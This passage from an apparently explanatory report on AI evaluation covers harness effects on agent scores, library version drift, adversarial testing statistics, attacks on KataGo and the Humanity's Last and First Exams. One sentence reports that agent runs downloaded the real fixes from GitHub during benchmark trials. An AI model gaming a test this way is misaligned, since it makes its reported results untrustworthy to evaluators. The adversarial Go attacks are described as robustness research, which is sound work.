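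Changes that cause no error may be harder for agents to handle. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered the information given to ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and compared several changes to the tools on one of them, Hunyuan-3-High. False tool descriptions lowered that model's success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a non-existent one lowered it by about 5. Each change was tested about 20 times, so these drops represent net losses of about four tasks and one task, and the difference could be chance. The result is plausible, though, because calling a missing tool causes an immediate error, whereas a false description gives the agent no warning.

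The researchers also read 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks it had solved with unaltered information. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong.

### The same model in a different harness

Changing the harness alters the tool names, call format and memory handling at once. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open models of about 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. Developers had fine-tuned the two models in the table on runs recorded in OpenHands, a popular open harness. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after fine-tuning, with transfer ratios relative to the gain in OpenHands.

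| Harness | SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | Ratio | Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 29.0 → 52.6 | – | 25.2 → 49.7 | – |
| Claude Code | 23.2 → 44.2 | 0.89 | 26.8 → 46.0 | 0.78 |
| OpenCode | 18.4 → 8.4 | −0.42 | 27.6 → 35.8 | 0.33 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 8.0 → 37.6 | 1.25 | 14.0 → 20.4 | 0.26 |

SWE-Lego did badly in OpenCode because OpenCode could not interpret the format of its tool calls, and most runs contained no usable action. This result is weak evidence about its ability to program. The gains from fine-tuning did transfer to mini-SWE-agent, an unfamiliar harness, where they were 6 points larger than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego scored 15 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, but the original model had scored 21 points lower.

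The Nebius model's gains mostly carried over to Claude Code, but much less to the other two harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models learn one harness's way of planning. That may be only part of the explanation, because asking the Nebius model to write a plan first added only about two points in Claude Code and OpenCode. A third model, trained on several formats, solved about half of the tasks in OpenHands and Claude Code but still only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

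The choice of harness can determine whether training seems to have helped. In *CoTrace*, supervised training appeared to cut a model's score on SWE-bench Lite from 34.7% to 24.7% when both versions ran in mini-SWE-agent. The trained version scored 35.0% in a harness developed alongside it, and the number of runs that ended without a proposed fix fell from 155 to 64. The original model also scored higher in a harness adapted to it, so the trained version's higher score doesn't show that the training helped.

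### Libraries that have changed

Software libraries also change their interfaces. A new version may rename a function or require an extra argument, while a model's training data still contains years of code written for older versions.

*LibEvoBench* (2026) tests models on successive versions of widely used Python libraries, without letting them look anything up. For most models, accuracy on functions that had changed fell as the versions got newer, while accuracy on unchanged functions stayed nearly flat, so the newer versions were not harder in general. The most likely cause of the drop is that the training data contained little code for the changed functions. Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference, presumably because models can't tell from a version number what changed. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which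 GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of 116 version-specific Python problems, even with ten attempts at each.

An agent with tools can check which version of a library a project uses and read its documentation. A fair test of this requires library changes that the model can't have seen. *Generative Compilation* (2026) looked for changes to public functions in the 100 most downloaded Rust libraries with recent releases, then built 30 tasks that require the changed functions.

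Companies often face the larger job of moving a whole project to a new version of something it depends on. *BeyondSWE* (Chen et al., 2026) includes such migrations among its 500 tasks from 246 projects. According to a summary on Daniel Vaughan's site, the Codex Knowledge Base, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness completed 48.6% of the migrations with web search. It completed 55 to 62% of the other three kinds of task, which include building a project from a written specification. The migrations may be harder for other reasons, so the lower score doesn't prove that unfamiliar versions were the problem.

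Web search improved results in 20 of 32 combinations of model and task type and made them worse in 10, partly because agents found instructions for a library's latest version and applied them to a project that used an older one. Agents therefore have to check that the documentation they read describes the installed version. None of these studies compares successive versions of a model on the same library changes, so it remains unclear how quickly models are improving at handling such changes.

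### Separating the model from the harness

An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, so a gain may come from either. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), researchers used an automatic process to improve a harness for GPT-5.4, then ran other models in it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 51.7% to 61.8% without any change to the model.

A crossed design, which runs every model in every harness on the same tasks, can separate the two. Following the method in *MedicalHarness* (2026), researchers can split each score into five parts:

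score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + chance.

A model's effect is its average score across harnesses minus the overall average, and a harness's effect is calculated the same way from its average across models. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model and harness score together than those two effects predict. Repeated runs are needed to distinguish this difference from chance.

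*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 practical tasks, such as updating business records and software projects. The overall average was 65.0 points. The model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8, and the harness Goose averaged 62.5. If the effects of model and harness simply added up, Qwen would have scored 50.3 in Goose (52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0). It scored 25.9, so the two evidently worked badly together.

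The table below splits the variation in the published scores in this way.

| Source of variation | All ten models | Without Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 51% | 71% |
| Harness | 11% | 11% |
| Interaction and chance | 38% | 17% |

The model mattered most, and one badly matched model accounted for much of the interaction between model and harness. But the harness could change which model scored higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Kimi-K3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code and lost to it by 3.0 in OpenClaw. Yao's team ran each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

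Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs to estimate the role of chance. They blocked internet access because 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs in early trials had downloaded the real fix from GitHub. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run with the same setup. Switching the model changed the outcome of 26%.

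Some harness effects were clearly larger than chance would explain. On a set of 445 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode did not let the model continue a response that had reached the length limit. Responses reached the limit in 34 OpenCode runs, and 33 of those runs failed.

Liu and Han's scores also show that the harness can affect how much a new model appears to improve on the previous one. When DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, the average number of hard tasks solved rose from 19 to 27 in OpenCode and from 22 to 23.5 in Claude Code, but fell from 22 to 20.5 in mini-SWE-agent. There were only 45 tasks, and the older model was run only once in two of the harnesses, so chance may explain much of this.

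*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader but less complete comparison of eight models on 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in a common harness called Terminus-2 and in its developer's own harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the strongest and weakest models differed by about 45 points, and the best and worst harnesses by about 9. The gap between models was larger because they ranged from leading ones to the very small GPT-5-nano. Among leading models alone, the choice of harness would matter relatively more.

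### A common harness or the developer's own

Researchers who prefer a common minimal harness want to compare models with the same tools and memory, so that no developer can raise its model's score by improving the surrounding software. But the choice of harness still affects which models do well. Terminus-2 takes a model through planning, execution and completion in a fixed order, whereas Claude Code and Codex let it go back and correct its work. A model that is good at revising may therefore look weaker under Terminus-2 than it is. A harness with only a command line may also favour models trained to use one.

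The argument for testing a model in its developer's own harness is that customers buy the two together, so the score measures what the finished product can do. The score is less useful to a company that plans to run the model in other software, because the gain may not carry over without the harness. Scores can differ greatly between harnesses, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

However, a developer's own harness is not always the best one for its models. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8 in OpenAI's Codex and 73.1 in OpenClaw, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did best in Claude Code, a competitor's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, which suggests that strong models can work well in several harnesses, at least on coding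 tasks, though their developers may have trained them in those harnesses.

To test whether a gain transfers, researchers would have to run the old and new models several times in a harness that neither was trained in. Mehta's team came close to this test with Kimi K2.7 Code, which also improved in a harness absent from its added training. Outsiders can rarely run the test on commercial models because developers seldom say which harnesses they used in training.

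## Why adversarially chosen tasks are a stronger test

A model used at a new company or in a new harness encounters unfamiliar tasks more or less by accident. In an adversarial test, a person or program picks tasks because the model is likely to fail them. The tasks must still be legitimate, with a right answer or a clear standard of success. Such tests can expose weaknesses that an ordinary benchmark would almost never reach, but their results are easy to misread.

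### Average and worst-case error

An ordinary benchmark estimates a model's average error on its own mix of tasks. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the benchmark and the model fails a fraction eᵢ of the tasks of that kind, the average error is

E = Σ pᵢeᵢ.

An adversary searches all valid tasks for those with the highest error rate, including rare tasks and tasks missing from the benchmark.

A benchmark score does limit how badly a model can do elsewhere, as long as the new setting contains only kinds of task that are in the benchmark and the model is as good at each kind as before. If no kind is more than k times as frequent in the new setting, every new share qᵢ is at most kpᵢ, so

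new error = Σ qᵢeᵢ ≤ k Σ pᵢeᵢ = kE.

The help desk in the first section failed to resolve 18% of calls when 20% of them were billing disputes. When that share rises to 80%, k is 4 and the limit is 72%, well above the actual error of 42%. The error reaches the limit only if every failure belongs to the kind of task that grows the most. Suppose a system fails on every invoice in a foreign currency and on nothing else. If these invoices make up 2% of the benchmark but 25% of the work at an import business, k is 12.5 and the system's error rises from 2% to 25%, which is the limit.

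*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) turns this reasoning into a test. It estimates the highest average error among all groups of cases that make up at least a share α of the data. This error can't exceed E/α. In the invoice example, the worst 8% of the benchmark consists of all the foreign invoices plus three times as many other tasks, and its error rate is 25%. The method can also start from the highest error a user would accept and find how small a group can be before its error might exceed that limit. If the import business could tolerate 10%, the benchmark result would be good enough for any mix of work that corresponds to at least a fifth of the benchmark.

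This method can only reweight cases that are already in the data. If the benchmark lacks a kind of task, no value of k is large enough, and the score sets no limit on the error for that kind. An adversarial test is stronger in the sense that a known worst-case error would limit the average error in every setting, whatever its mix of valid tasks, because an average can't exceed its largest term. In practice, though, a search for failures may miss the worst one.

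Users may also encounter a model's weak spots more often than its average performance suggests. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pillars halves every span, but the person still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. The illustration is theoretical and assumes that tasks lie along a line and that errors grow with distance from what the model knows. According to *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), a large gain may also barely change a benchmark score if few questions are at the difficulty where the gain occurred.

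### What random testing misses

A model with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 randomly chosen tasks in a row. If a model does pass all 300, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that its average error rate on that mix of tasks is below about 1%. But the model may still fail on rare kinds of task. If one task in 10,000 is of a kind that the model always fails, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has only a 9.5% chance of including one, and a tester would need about 30,000 tasks to raise that chance to 95%. A service that handles a million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

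Measuring such a small rate precisely takes even more trials. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about ten million random trials.

A targeted search can do much better because failures tend to cluster, and a tester who notices a cluster can concentrate on it. Kim's team varied the names and numbers in templates for school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In one template, half of a juggler's balls are golf balls, and a certain fraction of the golf balls are blue. The model gpt-oss-20b, set to reason briefly, rarely got this problem wrong, but 82% of its failures came when the fraction was 2/7. Two other models, each on a different template, had 81% and 86% of their failures at a single value.

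DeepMind researchers had shown in simpler simulations that searching for failures can take far fewer trials than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated human body to stay standing. The finished agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so thousands of random trials would probably have found no falls. The researchers then trained a second network to predict failures, using those of earlier versions of the agent that fell more often, and chose starting positions based on its predictions. This search typically found a fall within 33 attempts. In a driving simulator, it found a crash within about 5 attempts, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar situations to the earlier versions, so it could miss a weakness that appeared late in training.

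A tester can sometimes convert the results of such a search back into an ordinary failure rate. If P(x) is the probability of task x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the search, then after n trials

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ cᵢ P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ),

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose the search raises the share of a rare kind of task from one in 10,000 to one in 10. Each failure on that kind then counts as a thousandth of a failure. If 1,000 trials include 100 such tasks and the model fails them all, the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

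With this correction, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer trials than random testing to reach the same precision. On one template, two models with more than 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would be very unlikely to detect. The correction works only if the tester knows both P and Q. A template or simulator provides both, but people who invent hard questions can't say how likely they were to think of each one, and a company may not know how often each kind of request will arrive.

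### Choosing tasks after the model is fixed

Adversarial testing has a second advantage if the search for tasks starts after developers finish training the model. They can't have trained it on tasks that didn't exist yet, or tuned it until it passed them. The model could still succeed because its training covered similar tasks, but contamination is a much less likely explanation than it would be for a success on a public benchmark.

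This protection lasts for only one model. Once testers publish the failures, a developer can add similar tasks to the training data, and the next model may pass them without improving at anything else. Testers have to search for new failures to find out whether that model is harder to defeat. If they find them as easily as before, the developer has mostly fixed known faults, as we would expect if gains follow the training data.

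### What the search can't establish

A failure found by an adversary proves that a weakness exists, but not that it is common. Attacks on Go programs, for example, rely on positions that ordinary opponents hardly ever create. For a user who will never face an adversary, such a weakness may matter less than an ordinary mistake in one of every hundred emails.

Failing to find a weakness is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist when the search was more thorough. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness in calculating dates. If the search would find such a weakness 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 41%. If it would find the weakness 95% of the time, the chance falls to 5%. Nobody knows how likely a real search is to find a weakness, but testers can roughly estimate this by trying the same methods on an older model with known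 weaknesses.

The result also depends on which tasks count as valid. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) describes questions from a competition in which people wrote questions to defeat AI models. One question was who is president of the country represented by the second letter of BRICS, a group of countries including Brazil and Russia. People answered "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia". This question is fair and has a clear answer. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) gives an example of an unclear question, whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some pedants and officials have argued that it does. If a tester allows such questions, almost any model will have a high worst-case error.

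Faulty tasks are a particular danger here because searching for failures increases their share of the test. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 tasks, so the model is marked wrong when it answers them correctly. The table shows what a tester would collect by keeping every task the model appeared to fail.

| Accuracy on the 980 sound tasks | Sound tasks kept | Faulty tasks kept | Faulty share |
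|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 67% |

The better the model, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from faulty questions, as with errors in translated tests. Real benchmarks have the same problem. Experts who checked six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) traced 63% of the error cases they audited to flawed questions or reference answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and revised some of them. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on those questions rose from 19.0% to 48.9% after the revision. For image benchmarks, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that images which every model gets wrong are disproportionately mislabelled or impossible to identify.

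### Chance failures

Even if every task is sound, selecting the tasks a model fails can make it look worse than it is, because language models often give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Suppose a model passes each of 1,000 tasks 90% of the time. A tester who tries each task once and keeps the failures will have about 100 tasks, on which the model has scored zero. On a second attempt, the model will pass about 90 of them.

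If the tester publishes the 100 tasks as a hard benchmark, a new model that is no better than the old one will also score about 90%. Anyone who compares this with the old model's score of zero will report a gain of about 90 percentage points, even though the new model is no better. Chance variation in ratings distorted the re-created ImageNet test in much the same way.

Suppose one model has a 90% chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks on any attempt, while another always passes 900 of them and always fails the other 100. A single attempt at each task can't distinguish the two models, but repeated attempts can. The second model will fail the same 100 tasks every time, while the first has only a 0.01% chance of failing any given task four more times in a row. Over four attempts, the first model would pass nearly every task at least once, but only 66% of them all four times. *Humanity's First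 Exam* (2026) reports both kinds of score for this reason.

### Ranking models on another model's failures

Two equally good models can fail different tasks. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 tasks every time, and 40 of the failed tasks are the same for both. On the tasks that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. On the tasks that B failed, the scores are reversed. Neither set of tasks shows which model is better, because each was chosen from one model's failures.

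This affects published benchmarks such as SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI collected the questions adversarially against GPT-4's responses (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*), so a later model's lead over GPT-4 on this test partly reflects that the questions were meant to be hard for GPT-4.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect with 18 language models and four English test sets. Its filter trained many simple classifiers on the internal representations of one model, the adversary, and removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right. Each model served in turn as the adversary. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering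 with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Stronger adversaries therefore made the tests harder for every model, but the models' ranking changed with the adversary. The model used for filtering usually fell several places and never rose. Some of the changes in ranking were probably due to chance, since the scores were within ten points of each other. The stronger adversaries also selected examples on which the human labellers had disagreed more, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels.

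Using several adversaries reduces the unfairness. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied filters that keep a task only if too few models on a panel solve it. A model's own result matters only when the other results leave the task on the borderline, and the task is then kept only if the model fails it. Being on the panel can therefore never raise a model's score on the final set, compared with giving its place to an outside model, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

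On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, being on a randomly chosen panel of eight models lowered a model's score by an average of 4.07 points, compared with 0.39 points for a panel of 96. When four models on a panel of eight came from one family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower than they would have with a more varied panel.

MMLU-Pro, a widely used harder version of MMLU, began with a filter of this kind, in which Llama 2 and its relatives had four of the panel's eight votes. Li compared how models ranked on all the original MMLU questions and on those that survived. In each of the 36 pairs whose order clearly reversed, the model that fell behind was descended from Llama 2. Among 35 models that scored clearly above chance and were neither on the panel nor derived from a member of it, the order changed no more than random selection of questions would explain. Human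 reviewers also removed some questions after the filter, so the panel may not be responsible for every reversal. Rankings on a filtered benchmark are evidently more trustworthy for models that are unrelated to the panel and score clearly above chance.

### The dispute over adversarial benchmarks

In 2021, researchers argued over whether adversarial tests should replace ordinary benchmarks. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a website where people write examples meant to fool a current model and see its response at once. Other people check the examples that succeed. Developers then train stronger models, partly on the collected examples, and a new round begins. The approach built on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a test in which people wrote sentences that a model would misjudge but another person would judge correctly.

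Kiela's team mainly argues that models were reaching superhuman scores on ordinary benchmarks while still failing simple examples. Models that scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another could not exceed 50% on the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*. For critical systems that deal with people, the team considers the average case "much less interesting" than the worst case. They also want to measure progress by the share of attempts that fool a model. Across Dynabench's first four kinds of task, that share ranged from 33% to 44%.

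Bowman and Dahl agree that ordinary benchmarks had serious problems but reject adversarial selection as the remedy. A benchmark that keeps only the tasks one target model gets wrong no longer tests the skills that model has mastered, so a new model could lose those skills without scoring lower. Developers could also top the ranking with a model that is "different without being better", because the tasks on which it makes new mistakes would not be in the test. They might even avoid the target model's training data just to make their own model's errors different. Selecting failures also doesn't correct bad labels.

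Bowman and Dahl would rather build better ordinary benchmarks, with a full range of relevant tasks, careful labels and enough examples to detect small differences. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than a million dollars, even on optimistic assumptions.

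Kiela and colleagues concede that adversarial collection can produce unnatural examples, that writers may concentrate on one model's quirks, and that nobody can include future models in the search. In response, they propose targeting several models, keeping examples from earlier rounds and adding ordinary data. They put the cost of an *Adversarial NLI* example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary test sets, but hope that adversarial tests will stay useful for longer.

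The two sides partly want different things from a test. A fixed set of one model's failures is a poor way to rank models, and later results from Phang and Li support Bowman and Dahl on this. But a fair ranking on typical tasks won't show a hospital or a bank which rare request will make its chosen model fail. Bowman and Dahl themselves see a place for periodic competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. These avoid the unfairness of a fixed set because testers search for each model's own weaknesses.

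### A sound protocol

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new agent handles its invoices better than the old one. Before testers start looking for tasks that the agents fail, the company should decide which tasks count as valid, for example any invoice that its accountants could process from the same documents. Once both agents are final, testers write new tasks, with the same time, tools and number of attempts against each agent. If they also target a few unrelated models, the company can more easily tell whether a task is hard in general or only exploits a quirk of one agent.

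Accountants who haven't seen the agents' answers should solve each task independently, and the testers should discard any task the accountants disagree on. This check should cover the tasks the agents passed as well as those they failed. Checking only the failures would remove faulty tasks that lowered an agent's score but keep those that raised it.

Every agent should attempt each task that is kept several more times, starting from the same conditions. The attempt that led testers to select a task should not count towards the score. If testers record which agent they were targeting with each task, they can report that agent's results separately. The most useful figure for comparing old and new agents is the number of valid, repeatable failures testers found per hour or per hundred attempts against each agent.

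Alongside the search, the company should run both agents on a random sample of its ordinary invoices to measure how often they fail in normal work. It can then use its records to estimate how often the weaknesses the testers found would arise. If the new agent always fails on credit notes in two currencies, but the company sees only three a year, a person can handle them. The same weakness may be a reason to wait if the company is about to open a branch abroad.

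## What adversarially chosen tests have found

A tester who has collected questions that one model got wrong can give the next model those questions or search for new ones that it gets wrong. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about progress.

Two years after people wrote the questions in *Adversarial NLI*, newer models still scored no higher than 50% on its later rounds, where guessing gives about 33%. New searches on Dynabench also kept finding failures in newer models. Later projects have tested much stronger systems both on existing adversarial questions and by searching for new failures.

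### Attacks on Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines how play might continue. KataGo plays better when the search examines more positions per move.

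In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo. The attacker began with a random network, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. The researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo, then moved to stronger versions and deeper search as it began to win.

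The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, already far beyond human strength. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

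A Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other players have since used the same method to beat several other leading Go programs. Before this, many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness.

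The attacking program loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single rating of strength can describe all three results. KataGo probably has this weakness because it practised against an opponent with the same habits, so it had little chance to learn how to judge large rings. Its record against ordinary opponents was accurate, but it didn't show how well KataGo would play in positions those opponents never created.

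### Defences against old and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions to start 0.08% of its practice games. The original attacker then lost all 50 test games against a version from May 2023. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version when it used deeper search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining local patterns, with a transformer, the design used in language models. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version.

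| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, some practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, more practice still | 65,536 | 56% |
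| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. The win rates don't follow a steady trend, partly because some attackers had more training than others.

Every attacker in the table used some form of the ring attack. The rings differed in size, position and what lay inside them, but a person would find them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it had practised on, but little of that defence transferred even to similar rings. A separate attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

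The defences did increase the computing power that attacks needed. An attacker trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into that version. It won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

A later design, which combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network, looks more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), it cut the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But the test used 24 games supplied by Wang's team rather than an attacker trained to beat the new network, and every earlier defence had also done well against old attacks.

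The same problem appears in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that programs closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each played an opponent trained to beat it. The researchers trained only one such opponent per program, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge with adversarially chosen questions. The organisers tried each question on leading AI models and dropped it if any of them answered correctly. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to the exam's 2,500 questions (University of Sydney, 2026), which cover subjects including ancient Palmyrene inscriptions and the fine anatomy of birds (Texas A&M University, 2026).

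When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best score on the full set was 8%. The rule for selecting questions almost guaranteed a low starting score. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and if each offered five options, guessing on those alone would give a score of about 5% on the full set.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 reached 25% in 2025, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Gemini 3. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

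Some of the early increase may have come from models that were no better than the ones used to select the questions but made different mistakes. This can't explain most of the rise, because several leading models had failed each question, and a similar model would probably have failed most of them too. Models clearly became much better at this kind of question.

It is harder to say how they did so. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which gave it an advantage over models that can't look things up or run calculations. Most of the questions have also been public since early 2025, so a newer model may have seen them in training or found discussions of them online. Developers can also pay experts to write similar questions for training. The organisers can use a private set of questions to detect memorisation, but not to tell whether developers added training data on the same subjects.

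Errors in the answer key also make scores harder to interpret. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggesting that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions may be wrong. If the same were true of the whole exam, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 70%, and a higher score would suggest that a model had learned the answer key. But the estimate covers only two subjects. On HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026, so faulty questions are unlikely to account for much of the overall rise.

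The organisers would have to collect new questions to find out how hard it is to defeat current models.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers released *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of tasks that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

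The researchers collected elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and used them to define 23 basic skills. They wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. At least one of five models had to get a seed wrong at least once in four attempts. The seed also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. For each seed, the researchers wrote variants that changed details such as names or layout but needed the same skill. They kept a variant only if at least one model in a slightly larger panel also got it wrong.

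This produced 315 families of related questions. Four people attempted each seed without calculators, web search or AI, and the researchers kept the 251 families whose seed at least three of them had solved. An audit then removed 115 of these, nearly half, for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. This shows how much checking adversarially chosen questions need. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 58% of the questions include an image.

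The researchers gave 18 models six attempts at each question, without tools. If c of the six attempts are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

success on one try = c / 6

success at least once in four = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

success on all four = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4).

A model that answers correctly five times out of six scores 83% on the first measure and 100% on the second. It scores 33% on the third, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts avoid the wrong answer.

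The strictest measure multiplies the third score across the four questions in a family. It estimates the chance that 16 attempts, four at each question, all succeed. A model that always solves two of the questions and solves each of the others in five out of six attempts scores 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%. The table gives results for eight of the models, in percent.

| Model | One try | At least once in four | All four | All 16 in a family |
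|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

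The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. They would have averaged only about 60% if each attempt had failed independently at the same rate, but their failures were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

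These figures don't show that the best models are less reliable than people, because the researchers did not test people on the variants or on repeated attempts. There is therefore no human score to compare with the 85.8%. On the seeds that the researchers kept, a single person was right 90.8% of the time. If a person had that accuracy on every question and their mistakes were independent, they would answer all four questions in a family correctly about 68% of the time, with one attempt at each.

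### What the models got wrong

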